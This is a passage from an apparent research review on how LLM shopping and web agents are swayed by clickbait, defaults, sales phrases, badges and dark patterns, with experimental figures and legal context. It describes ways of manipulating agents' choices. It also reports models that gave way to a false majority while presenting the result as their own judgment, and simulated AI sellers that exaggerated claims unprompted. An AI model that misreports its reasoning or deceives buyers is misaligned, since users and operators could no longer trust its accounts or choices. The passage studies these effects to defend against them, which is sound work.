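Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, analyzed 2.9 million Moltbook posts. Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, neutral ones 0.43 and positive ones 0.38. These figures do not establish that emotional wording attracts agents, because the researchers did not change any wording, and negative posts may also differ in subject, author and length.

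Other studies of the site suggest that these differences matter. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that posts about security threats drew about 60% more comments than comparable posts not tied to an event, while making a strong claim did not increase comments. Security warnings often read as negative, so some of the apparent appeal of negativity may come from the subject. In *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), which covers only scientific discussions, sentiment had almost no correlation with comments (−0.01) or upvotes (0.03).

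*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that questions on Moltbook were associated with 1.8 times as much engagement and emojis with 1.6 times, but a post's length and its author's reputation were much stronger predictors. It also attributes much of the commenting to a routine that prompts agents to act at set intervals. Comments on Moltbook are therefore a poor proxy for clicks by an agent that needs an answer.

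### The inference from product titles

There is no direct test of whether clickbait sways which pages agents choose, so the worry that it does rests mainly on a product-title experiment by Yao and colleagues. When shown four copies of one product under different titles, many of their models preferred the title that sounded biggest. If headlines affect models as product titles do, and clickbait shares whatever made those titles attractive, an agent should prefer a page with a clickbait headline to an equally useful page with a plain one.

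Both conditions are doubtful. Unlike the four copies, search results differ in how well they answer the question, and in Blankenstein and colleagues' study, a close match to the request was the best predictor of tool choices. A clickbait headline that says "this" instead of naming its subject gives the model less to match, which could make the model less likely to choose it.

The big titles also added grand words, whereas clickbait typically leaves out information. The experiment's closest match to clickbait was the "eye-catching" version, which beat the original titles but did barely better than chance overall. This supports at most a modest preference for lively headlines when the results are otherwise equal, and gives no reason to expect an agent to pass over a page that plainly answers the question.

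### Why an accurate filter can still fail

An operator could run a detector on the search results and delete whatever it flags. How well this works depends on how common clickbait is. The best detector by Michaluk and colleagues had a precision of 92% and a recall of 90% on a test set that was about half clickbait, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7.6% of the honest headlines. If only 100 of 1,000 search results were clickbait, the filter would delete about 90 of them and about 68 of the 900 honest results, so more than 40% of the deleted pages would be honest.

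The filter would also delete some kinds of pages more often than others. If it makes the same mistakes as the prompted models in the Croatian study, it will remove urgent or surprising news and keep calm headlines that withhold the main fact. Anđelić and colleagues warn that such a filter could suppress real journalism. In principle, a headline can be lively without being clickbait. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, use one model to steer headlines toward engaging wording and another to steer them away from clickbait.

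It might help to label the specific tactics a headline uses, such as exaggeration or a curiosity gap. In *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to do this. An operator could use these labels to keep pages whose headlines contain sensational adjectives and remove pages whose headlines make misleading claims.

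If the operator keeps the flagged pages and passes the labels to the agent, the agent still has to decide how to act on the labels. It may behave as before, as most models did when a prompt warned them about commercial tools. Opening a flagged page can also be right, because a page with a silly headline may be the only one with the answer.

A model's judgment of a headline can also differ from its own choice. When Jung and An asked Haiku 5.5 which of two headlines readers had clicked more, it was right 61% of the time. Asked which one it would click itself, it chose the readers' favorite only 51% of the time. A model could likewise call a headline clickbait and still open the page.

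Replacing the headline might work better than deleting the page. Researchers already collect "spoilers", short texts that supply the fact a clickbait headline omits, and one public dataset contains about 4,000 posts with them. A program could open each result, write a plain one-line description, and show the agent that instead of the headline. This would remove the curiosity gap and keep the page available, but the program would have to read every result in advance. The description would still repeat any false claim in the article, so the agent would have to check the facts elsewhere.

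## Whether more reasoning protects an agent

Most of the remedies discussed so far change what an agent reads, but an operator can also have the model reason for longer before it chooses. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and their providers let operators set how much. Almost any model will also write out some reasoning if the prompt tells it to think step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

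Writing out a comparison of two kettles might help a model disregard "world-class", which adds no information. But a claim such as "most buyers preferred this one" offers a reason to choose a product, and a model may give it more weight the longer it searches for reasons.

### Automatic and reflective nudges

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) predicted that reasoning would weaken automatic nudges and strengthen reflective ones. The distinction comes from dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. An automatic (Type 1) nudge works without any thought from the shopper. For example, a shop may preselect one of two cartons of milk, and a shopper who does nothing will get it. A reflective (Type 2) nudge gives the shopper information to consider,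 such as a label saying that one carton has the highest customer satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues use the theory only to describe behavior and don't claim that models have two systems.

Each agent in the experiment used a web browser to buy tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta for a meal with friends. For each item, the shop showed two products side by side, each with a picture and a short description. A third of the agents saw no nudge, a third found one product in each pair already selected, and a third saw a satisfaction label on one product in each pair. The nudge favored one set of products for half the agents and the other set for the rest, so if it had no effect, agents would choose the favored products 50% of the time.

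The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. They switched reasoning off for half the agents and set it to high for the other half. Each combination of model, nudge and reasoning setting had 100 agents, for a total of 3,600 agents and 21,600 choices.

The average results supported both predictions. Without a nudge, agents picked the favored product about half the time at either setting. Preselection raised its share to 92% with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning, while the satisfaction label raised it to 96% and 98%. (These are a statistical model's estimates for a typical agent, so the raw shares may differ by a few points.)

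Halimeh and colleagues report the effect of reasoning as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 92% means odds of about 11.5 to 1. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the preselected product (ratio 0.51, 95% range 0.41 to 0.62) and multiplied the odds of choosing the labeled product by 1.71 (1.26 to 2.20). Agents with reasoning off already chose the labeled product 96% of the time, so reasoning could add at most 4 percentage points, and it added about 2. The paper's description of this change as an increase in susceptibility of about 70% makes it sound large.

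The shop copies a 2021 experiment with people, who responded less to both nudges than the agents did. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to keep the preselected product, but the link was weak and inconsistent.

### The effects in each model

These are the favored product's shares for each model, first with reasoning off and then with high reasoning.

| Model | Preselected product | Product with satisfaction label |
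|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84%, 73% | 99.7%, 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89%, 88% | 91%, 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84%, 48% | 98%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93%, 88% | 83%, 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100%, 99% | 97%, almost 100% |

With reasoning, the rate at which Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the preselected option fell by 36 percentage points, to chance level. The average drop for the other five models was only 4 points. GPT-5.4-mini accounts for most of the rise with the label.

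Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects influence from one kind of nudge to another, but no single model clearly became both more resistant to preselection and more responsive to the label. GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models clearly became more resistant to preselection, while GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku clearly became more responsive to the label. GPT-5.4 followed the label slightly less with high reasoning. The redirection therefore appears only in an average over different models. But some models may already have followed the label too often for an increase to show. Claude Sonnet chose the labeled product all 1,200 times, so more reasoning could not have raised that figure.

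The reasoning settings also differed between companies. To check them, the researchers had each model count letters in words such as "raspberry" and invented ones such as "waspbewwy". Accuracy rose from 80% with reasoning off to 99% with high reasoning. But the two Claude models were right every time at both settings, probably because they usually spelled out the word in their visible answers when reasoning was off. The OpenAI models almost never did this. Switching reasoning off therefore doesn't always stop a model from working through a problem, since it can do so in its visible answer. The effects on the Claude models may have been weak only because their two settings were too similar.

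Following the label may not have been a mistake, either. A high satisfaction rate, if true, is a fact about the product, and the agents otherwise had little more than a picture and a short description. As with ABxLab's "best seller" claims, the agents couldn't know that the label was worthless as evidence.

This suggests a simpler explanation for the average results, which is that reasoning makes agents rely more on information about the product. An agent that reasons more would ignore preselection more often, because it gives little information about the milk's quality, but would use a satisfaction rate, which gives some. An experimenter could test this by replacing the satisfaction label with pure praise such as "world-class". If reasoning also strengthened the effect of praise, there would be much better reason to fear that reasoning makes agents easier to persuade.

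### A game in which information costs points

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses a game in which anyone can calculate how good each choice was. The May 2025 preprint covers eight models, and the version Cherep et al. published in June 2026 covers 14.

The game shows a table in which each column is a basket and each row a type of prize. The value of each prize is visible, but the number of prizes in each basket, from 0 to 10, is hidden. The agent can pay to reveal cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then chooses a basket. Its score is

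*p*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*b*₂ + … − the cost of revealing cells

where *p*ᵢ is the value of prize *i* and *b*ᵢ the number of those prizes in the chosen basket. Suppose prize A is worth 19 points and prize B 11. A basket with eight As and three Bs is worth 8 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 185 points, and an agent that paid to reveal both cells would keep 181. The prize values always add up to 30, so a random choice earns 150 points on average. The best possible strategy earns about 184.

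The researchers added three nudges:

- **Default.** The game offers one basket, which the agent can accept at once or decline. It is the basket with the most prizes, whatever they are worth.
- **Suggestion.** The game recommends a basket and reveals its most plentiful prize for free. An early suggestion comes at the start, and a late one adds a new basket after the agent has made a provisional choice.
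- **Highlighting.** Cells in one randomly chosen row cost 1 point to reveal instead of 3.

In an earlier study of the same game, people ended up with the default basket 88% of the time when the game offered it and 51% when it did not. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took the default basket every time. People accepted early suggestions 35% of the time and late ones 25%. Eight models accepted early suggestions significantly more often than people did, and many accepted between 42% and 77% of the late ones.

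In games with highlighting where the cheap row did not hold the most valuable prize, people still revealed their first cell from that row 57% of the time. GPT-5 Mini did so 95% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so every time.

Responding strongly to a nudge was sometimes reasonable, because the nudges changed what the agent knew or paid. The default was often a good basket. In the preprint, the four models that always took it averaged about 180 points, compared with 175 for people, although the difference was not statistically significant. A suggestion can also be useful. In one example, the recommended basket has eight prizes worth 19 points each, and those 152 points alone are more than the average basket is worth. Similarly, an agent choosing between rows worth 13 and 16 points may do well to start with the 13-point row if it costs a third as much to reveal.

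The clearest mistakes came after late suggestions, when the 2025 models often replaced a basket they had already chosen with a worse one. Such a shopping agent would put the right kettle in the cart, then swap it for a worse one that the shop recommended at checkout.

### Prompts, examples and thinking time

Chain-of-thought prompting did little to make models less sensitive to the nudges. Examples of human play helped more, but mainly by making the models search more like people. The researchers put 12 games played by people into the prompt and compared how many cells the models and people revealed. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. In the default game, GPT-4o's gap fell from more than 0.7 to at most 0.34, but the examples did not remove the models' extra sensitivity to nudges.

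Among models trained to reason, only the strongest did better. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on any of the three nudges. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on defaults and suggestions but not on highlighting. The smaller reasoning models were among the most sensitive in the study, with o3 Mini taking the default 100% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 99%.

Cherep et al. then varied how much reasoning three of the strongest models could do. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at its minimal setting, but at medium it took the default less often than people did. Its acceptance of early suggestions fell only from 64% at minimal to 60% at low, but at medium it no longer differed significantly from people's.

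Higher reasoning settings did not bring these gains in two other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more likely to start in the wrong highlighted row when its reasoning budget rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Claude 4.5 Sonnet hardly changed between low and medium, probably because it used about the same amount of reasoning at both settings.

The extra resistance is also expensive. In the default game, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at the low reasoning setting as at minimal, and about 100 times as much at medium. An operator could more easily afford this for an occasional large purchase than for thousands of small ones. Even with the extra reasoning, the agent would be about as sensitive to these nudges as people, who also followed them.

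### When reasoning helps

Both studies suggest that reasoning reduces the effect of defaults, at least in some models. For recommendations, the results differ. GPT-5 followed the game's suggestions less when it reasoned more, but the grocery agents followed satisfaction labels slightly more.

One likely reason is that agents in the game could pay to look inside a suggested basket if they doubted it, while agents in the grocery shop had no way to check a satisfaction rate. Reasoning may therefore protect agents mainly when they have better evidence to reason about. The web-shop test by Cherep and colleagues fits this idea, since persuasive phrases strongly affected o3 and GPT-5 when products had the same rating and price, but only modestly when ratings and prices differed.

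*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could pick the better of two answers when told, falsely, that most people preferred the worse one. Across four sets of questions, the false statement lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 by an average of 33 points and that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, by 21. The paper says that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this cue, but its results show R1 losing less accuracy than V3 on all four sets. Still, R1's accuracy on one set dropped from 73% to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

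The main evidence against reasoning as a defense comes from *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025). They tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, page designs meant to trick users into something they don't want, such as paying for shipping the shop has preselected. They report that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned for longer. The tricks included invented popularity claims and testimonials, which misled the agents in 60% to 94% of attempts and people in 18%.

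Yet in the same study, GPT-5 fell for 71% of the dark patterns on the generated websites and the older GPT-4o fell for 79%, so more capable models are not always easier to trick. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) also found that the best-performing agents were the most vulnerable, and attributed this partly to weaker agents not getting far enough in a task to encounter the dark pattern. This can explain little of the results for the six agents that Cuvin and colleagues compared in most detail, because those agents completed at least 98% of the tasks without the dark patterns.

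More reasoning seems to partly protect an agent against cues that it can compare with better evidence. It probably does little when two products differ only in how loaded their wording is, because the agent has no better evidence to find. Neither Halimeh and colleagues nor Cherep et al. tested pure praise, so this is an inference from other cues.

Directing an agent's reasoning may help more than lengthening it. Wang and colleagues told models to examine their own reasoning critically, which reduced the biases by up to 16% on factual questions and 10% on questions of preference. Halimeh and colleagues propose a separate step before any important action, in which the agent checks its choice against the user's criteria. They did not test this, but it would give the agent something specific to reason about. For a user who wants a quiet kettle under $40, the agent would check noise and price,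 and a popularity claim would be irrelevant to both.

### What agents write about their choices

Neither of the two main studies reports how often the agents' written reasoning mentions the nudge, so neither shows whether an operator could catch a misled agent by reading it. Halimeh et al. used browser software that logs the agents' reasoning, but their published analysis of written reasoning covers only the letter-counting task. Cherep et al. studied the agents' strategies by looking at which cells the agents revealed.

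Wang and colleagues read some of the reasoning from two models that saw a false majority opinion. The models began by judging the answers on their merits, noticed that the majority disagreed, and gradually changed their criteria until the majority's answer ranked highest. They still presented the result as their own judgment. The reasoning mentions the majority, but a user who reads only the final explanation could miss its influence. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern from examples and do not say how common it is.

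The reasons a model writes can also differ from what determines its answer. In the letter-counting task, models sometimes listed the letters correctly in their reasoning and then gave the wrong total. Some providers may return only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out the cue.

Researchers could use the grocery experiment's logs to estimate how often agents' written reasons omit a cue that changed their choice. With high reasoning, the satisfaction label raised the favored product's share from about 50% to 98%, so it must have changed at least 48 of every 100 choices. If only 30 of every 100 written reasons mentioned the label, at least 18 would have omitted it even though it changed the choice. The true number could be higher, because some agents may mention the label when explaining a choice they would have made anyway. The same calculation would work for preselection, which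 agents may be less likely to mention, since an agent that keeps the preselected coffee can praise its flavor instead.

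## What sellers gain and what users and operators lose

When a phrase changes an agent's choice, one seller gains a sale and another loses it. The user loses only if the product costs more or suits them less than the one the agent would otherwise have picked. Most experiments so far count choices without measuring money. Two studies come closer to measuring financial effects. One tracks market share in a mock shop, and the other measures how much extra an agent will pay for a product with a sales phrase.

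### Badges in a mock marketplace

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock marketplace called ACES. An AI agent gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and a request to buy something suitable for a typical person. The products are Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

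For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, randomly changed prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly placed three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a notice that only a few units remained. They then fitted a statistical model in which each feature raises or lowers a product's score. If an agent picks a product with probability π, and the product gains a feature with coefficient β, the new probability is

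π′ = π*e*^β / (1 − π + π*e*^β)

For Claude, "Overall Pick" has a β of 1.06, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by *e*^β, or about 2.89. A product with a 10% share would rise to 24.3% (0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289)).

| Tag added to a product with a 10% share | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Only a few remaining | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
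| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The scarcity row follows from the published coefficients, and only Gemini's drop is statistically significant.

A seller can't write "Overall Pick" into a listing, because the platform awards it. An agent may be right to trust such a badge if the platform bases it on something relevant. An advertiser may gain more from a better position than it loses from the "Sponsored" label. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row increased its share of Claude's selections about fivefold.

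Comparing a tag's coefficient with the one for price gives the price increase that would cancel the tag's benefit. For "Overall Pick", that increase is 92% for Claude, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. The largest figures are extrapolations, since about 95% of the randomized prices were between 56% and 180% of the original. The experiment therefore barely tested the statistical model's prediction that the badge would let a seller more than double its price with Gemini.

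### A seller rewrites one title

In the seller experiment, Allouah and colleagues first ran each buying model 200 times per category on the original listings, shuffling only the positions. They then picked one product at random from those with any sales. They gave GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales figures. They asked it for a more appealing title with no invented features or irrelevant keywords. They then put the new title on the page and repeated the same 200 shuffles.

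| Buying model | Average gain in market share, in points | Significant gains, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | Toilet paper 15.4, phone cover 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 | Mousepad 21.8, office lamp 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 | Phone cover 23.6, toothpaste 9.0 |

The gains were very uneven. In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and category, the new title made no significant difference. The six gains in the table account for about 95 of the 105 points gained in total, so the other 18 combinations gained an average of only about half a point. Among 24 tests, about one would look significant by chance, so one of the 9-point gains could be luck. Chance is a poor explanation for the larger ones. (The researchers also describe a 5.3-point gain for the mousepad with Claude as significant, which would bring the count to seven.)

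The mousepad's old title called it a "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and scattered its features among several names for the same thing. The new title begins "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad", puts the non-slip and waterproof features nearer the front, and drops most of the repetition. The extra sales came at the expense of Amazon Basics and other rivals.

The new title contains no praise. "Large" is vague, but both titles give the dimensions, and the other details were already in the old title. So the experiment shows what a seller can earn by rewriting a title for a model, but it is not evidence that loaded wording produces the gain.

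If agents bought 10,000 mousepads a month from such a page at $15 each (invented figures), GPT-4.1's average gain of 5.6 points would bring the seller about 560 extra sales a month, worth $8,400, and its rivals would lose the same number. Since rewriting a title costs almost nothing, a seller has good reason to try it even if three in four attempts have no clear effect.

These figures come from one rewrite by one seller, on a page with no detailed product descriptions. No published study appears to have measured this effect in live sales.

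### When the buying model changes

A seller who tunes a title to one model depends on that model staying the same. During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers repeated some of their tests on the same listings. The Fitbit Versa lost 25.1 points of market share and Kenmore's washing machine lost 25.6, both more than the largest gain from a new title. Different products also became the top sellers in office lamps and toilet paper. The preview version had slightly favored products in the bottom row, while its replacement favored the top row.

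Gemini's behavior also shifted under the same name. Between early August and late September 2025, its coefficient for the top row rose from 0.34 to 0.66. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed.

The researchers did not report testing the rewritten titles on both versions of Gemini, so we don't know whether a gain would last after an update. There is some reason to doubt it, because the mousepad title that gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 gained only 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini.

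### Putting a price on a sentence

Buecheler and colleagues measured a price-equivalent, the premium at which a model picks the product with the phrase only half the time. It is a more direct measure of how much more a user pays, which market share doesn't show.

This is how they calculated it for GPT-4o and the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers."

1. They used six pairs of headphones and eight premiums (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%). With 24 trials for each pair and premium, that makes 1,152 trials.
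2. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the sentence in all 144 trials.
3. Its share crossed one half between the 12% and 18% premiums, and a straight line between those two points put the price-equivalent at 12.9%.
4. On headphones that cost $130, 12.9% is about $17.

The 95% range runs from 10.9% to 17.1%, or about $14 to $22. That range is too narrow for an individual product, because the six pairs had price-equivalents from 10% to more than 26%. When the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning, the overall figure varied between 10.2% and 17.7%.

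The next table compares the models, again with headphones. The last column shows each model's choices between two otherwise identical products when neither had a phrase and one cost 10% more.

| Model | Best seller, 10,000 customers | #1 best seller, 100,000 customers | "Recommended by audio experts" | Few left | Picked the pricier identical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1% |
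| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 44% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

The last column matters because a price-insensitive model can accept a large premium even when the phrase is weak. That probably explains why Nova Micro kept choosing the best seller at more than twice its rival's price. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 almost never paid 10% more for an identical product, so a sentence that got them to do so must have had a strong effect.

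Claude Sonnet's low overall figures could also hide a sizable premium on some products. Its overall price-equivalent for the 10,000-customer sentence was 1.8%, but the median for the six pairs was 10.0%. The two can differ because the overall figure averages the choices before finding the halfway point, and products for which Claude quickly stopped favoring the phrase pulled the average down.

Jev, which TypeSafe AI built for decisions, returns a probability for each option instead of text. Most phrases had little effect on its choices, but the claim of 100,000 customers did sway them. Supplying the same product information as structured data raised the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer sentence from 2.0% to 10.8%.

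One smaller test comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. The researchers had a language model write 12 truthful versions of one product description, all with the same facts and the same popularity and scarcity claims. For GPT-4o, the effects of these versions were equivalent to price changes of 2.3% to 8.0%. Wording therefore mattered even with the claims fixed, but less than the choice of claim did. The test used only one pair of products, so the range could be quite different for others.

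Price-equivalents from different experiments are hard to compare. In ACES, the top row was worth a 113% price increase for Claude Sonnet 4, while in the headphone test, the first position was worth only 1.2% for Claude Sonnet. The layouts differed, but the likely reason is that ACES products varied in many ways, so a higher price deterred the agent less. The two headphones were identical, which left price as almost the only thing to compare. The monetary value of a position or phrase depends on how much price matters to the agent in that choice.

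### What users lose

The title experiment and ABxLab's fully matched test found large shifts in what agents chose, but neither measured a loss to the user, because the options were identical or matched on rating and price.

The headphone test comes much closer to measuring a loss. GPT-4o almost always chose the cheaper of two identical headphones when neither had a phrase. When one of them carried the 10,000-customer sentence, the model chose it half the time at a price about $17 higher, so the average overpayment was roughly $8.50. Users could lose more in total at a smaller premium. For example, if the model paid $10 extra in a hypothetical 90% of cases, the average overpayment would be $9.

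The overpayment is a clear loss only if the sentence is false or gives no useful information about quality, and the researchers treated the sales claims as true. They also say that a price-equivalent doesn't measure welfare or what a particular user would be willing to pay.

Agents can cost users money even without a sales phrase. Allouah and colleagues showed models eight products that were identical except that one was 10% cheaper. GPT-4.1 chose a full-price product in 1.2% of trials and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 32.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the cheaper one. Averaged over all purchases, GPT-4.1 overpaid by about 0.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 3%. In some failures, the models detected the lower price but rejected it as a display error or a temporary discount.

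Small differences in rating caused more mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the product with a 0.1-star advantage in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%. The loss from these mistakes is harder to estimate, since 0.1 stars may matter very little to a buyer.

The tool experiments give the clearest evidence of a worse fit. Praise led agents to pick tools that couldn't do the job, such as a newsletter tool limited to three recipients. Those picks were a loss no matter how much anyone values a best seller.

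Telling an agent that the user cares about price can greatly reduce the premium it accepts for a product with a favorable label. Allouah and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in the sentence "The user is price sensitive." Their estimates imply that Gemini would accept a 107% higher price for a product labeled "Overall Pick" without the sentence, but only about 4% more with it. The premium fell from 39% to 1% for GPT-4.1 and from 48% to zero for Claude. However, the sentence also made the agents give less weight to ratings, so a user who wants a durable kettle might regret adding it.

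### What operators risk

An operator runs the same model for many users, so a phrase that works once may work thousands of times. A seller can find such a phrase by testing, without understanding why it works. Buecheler and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. For each of five headphone pairs, they measured the price-equivalents of nine phrases, chose the strongest, which was always an expert recommendation, and tested it again. Its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine, with a 95% range of 8.7 to 17.8.

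The repeated test matters because the top result of any nine is likely to be partly luck. Most of the advantage remained on new trials, so an operator should expect sellers to find strong phrases by trial and error, and can run the same search to find them first.

Sales can also become concentrated when many shoppers use the same model. In ACES, Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models, and some brands of stapler were never selected. This doesn't necessarily hurt users, since the favored watch may be the best one for a typical person. But changing how one agent chooses can redirect more business than changing how one shopper does.

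The uneven results for the mousepad suggest that using several models would limit the reach of a phrase tuned to one of them. But it offers less protection against popular claims that work on many models. For example, the claim of 100,000 customers had a price-equivalent of at least 8% in every model in the table.

The studies did not measure the operator's own losses, such as refunds, complaints or customers who stop using the agent. These losses depend on whether users notice the agent's mistakes. A buyer who overpays by $17 for good headphones may never find out, while one whose newsletter reaches only three people soon will. An operator that relies on complaints would miss many overpayments, so it should check prices itself. It should also repeat its tests after every model update and occasionally in between, because Gemini's behavior shifted.

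### The pressure on honest sellers

If a rival can write "best-selling model" and charge 12.9% more while keeping half the sales, a seller without that claim has to cut its price to keep up. If the product with the claim cost $130, GPT-4o would split its choices evenly only if the plain product cost about $115. The honest seller has to give up about $15 per sale, lose sales, or copy the claim.

The evidence that sellers can gain by changing their wording is much stronger than the evidence that honest sellers will copy them. In ACES, only one seller changed its title. The model of competing tool providers described earlier explains why each would want to add praise, and AI sellers did inflate their claims in *Toolflation*'s simulated market. Neither measured how human sellers respond when they lose business to an exaggerated listing.

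The ACES titles suggest that sellers with cluttered titles may gain sales without exaggerating, by putting accurate features first. The advantage lasts only until their rivals tidy their titles too, but users would then have clearer listings to choose from.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, tried to estimate what happens when platforms and sellers both adapt, using a simulation with one platform and six sellers. The shopping agent is a formula rather than a language model. It adds up quality, price and assumed biases toward position, badges, manipulative descriptions and decoys. Without communicating, the platform learns how to rank products, and the sellers learn how much to manipulate their descriptions and how much to bid for a better position.

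Affonso measures consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The changes in surplus below are relative to an honest market ranked by quality.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The gain in the second row is surprising. When products were still ranked by quality, better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more manipulation, so manipulative descriptions tended to point the agent toward better products. Once rankings depended entirely on bids, weak sellers could buy the top places and the gain disappeared.

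These percentages depend heavily on the assumed parameters. The difference in quality between the best and worst products adds only about 0.1 to a product's score, while one step of manipulation can add 0.5 and a badge adds 1.2, so the agent is easy to exploit by design. In ACES, a rating just 0.1 stars higher added about 0.5 to 0.8 on a similar scale. Ratings aren't the same as quality, but the gap suggests that the simulated agent gives quality too little weight. When Affonso tripled that weight, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 to 10.6 points.

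The simulation gives little evidence that loaded descriptions are the main danger. Position bias alone reduced consumer surplus by 29.4%, while description bias alone increased it by 10.3%. Prices were fixed, so the simulation can't show whether sellers would use persuasive wording to charge more.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates two sellers who can respond to an AI buyer by complicating their prices, rather than by using persuasive words. If every combination of seller strategies is equally likely, consumers do better when the buyer has a calculator than with disclosure. Once the sellers choose strategies in their own interest, the lowest possible consumer surplus is 53.06 with disclosure and 32.92 with the calculator. These are worst cases, so they don't prove that disclosure would do better on average. But they illustrate why an agent that does well on fixed listings might help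 users less after sellers adjust to it. A defense against loaded wording could also become less effective, and testing this would require sellers who can rewrite their copy in response.

### Who is legally responsible

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's consumer authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), addresses businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for example to recommend products. It tells them that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible", and that they should train their agents properly to comply with consumer law.

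A shop therefore could not excuse an illegal claim by saying that its AI system wrote it. This matters for behavior like that in *Toolflation*, where AI sellers exaggerated without being told to. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that the CMA's guidance is not legally binding. The consumer law behind it is binding, and according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, breaches can lead to fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

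The U.S. Federal Trade Commission has a general mandate to protect people from unfair or deceptive practices, as the FTC (2026) told a Senate committee. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy on AI companies that manipulate their systems contrary to what consumers reasonably expect. The proposal is open to public comment and may change, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

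The concern there is hidden steering by the company that provides the AI. This seems to include an operator that advertises an impartial shopping agent while secretly favoring a partner's kettles. The case is different when a seller's wording sways the agent without the operator's knowledge, because the operator has not chosen to steer anyone.

According to Reed Smith, a material claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A false claim of 100,000 customers could plausibly meet that test whether a person or an agent reads it. True or empty wording is harder to classify as deceptive. A person might ignore the phrase "recommended by audio experts", but it led GPT-4o to accept a price almost 20% higher. If the user never sees the phrase, it is unclear who has been misled, and whether the test should be based on how a reasonable person would read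 it or on how the agent responds.
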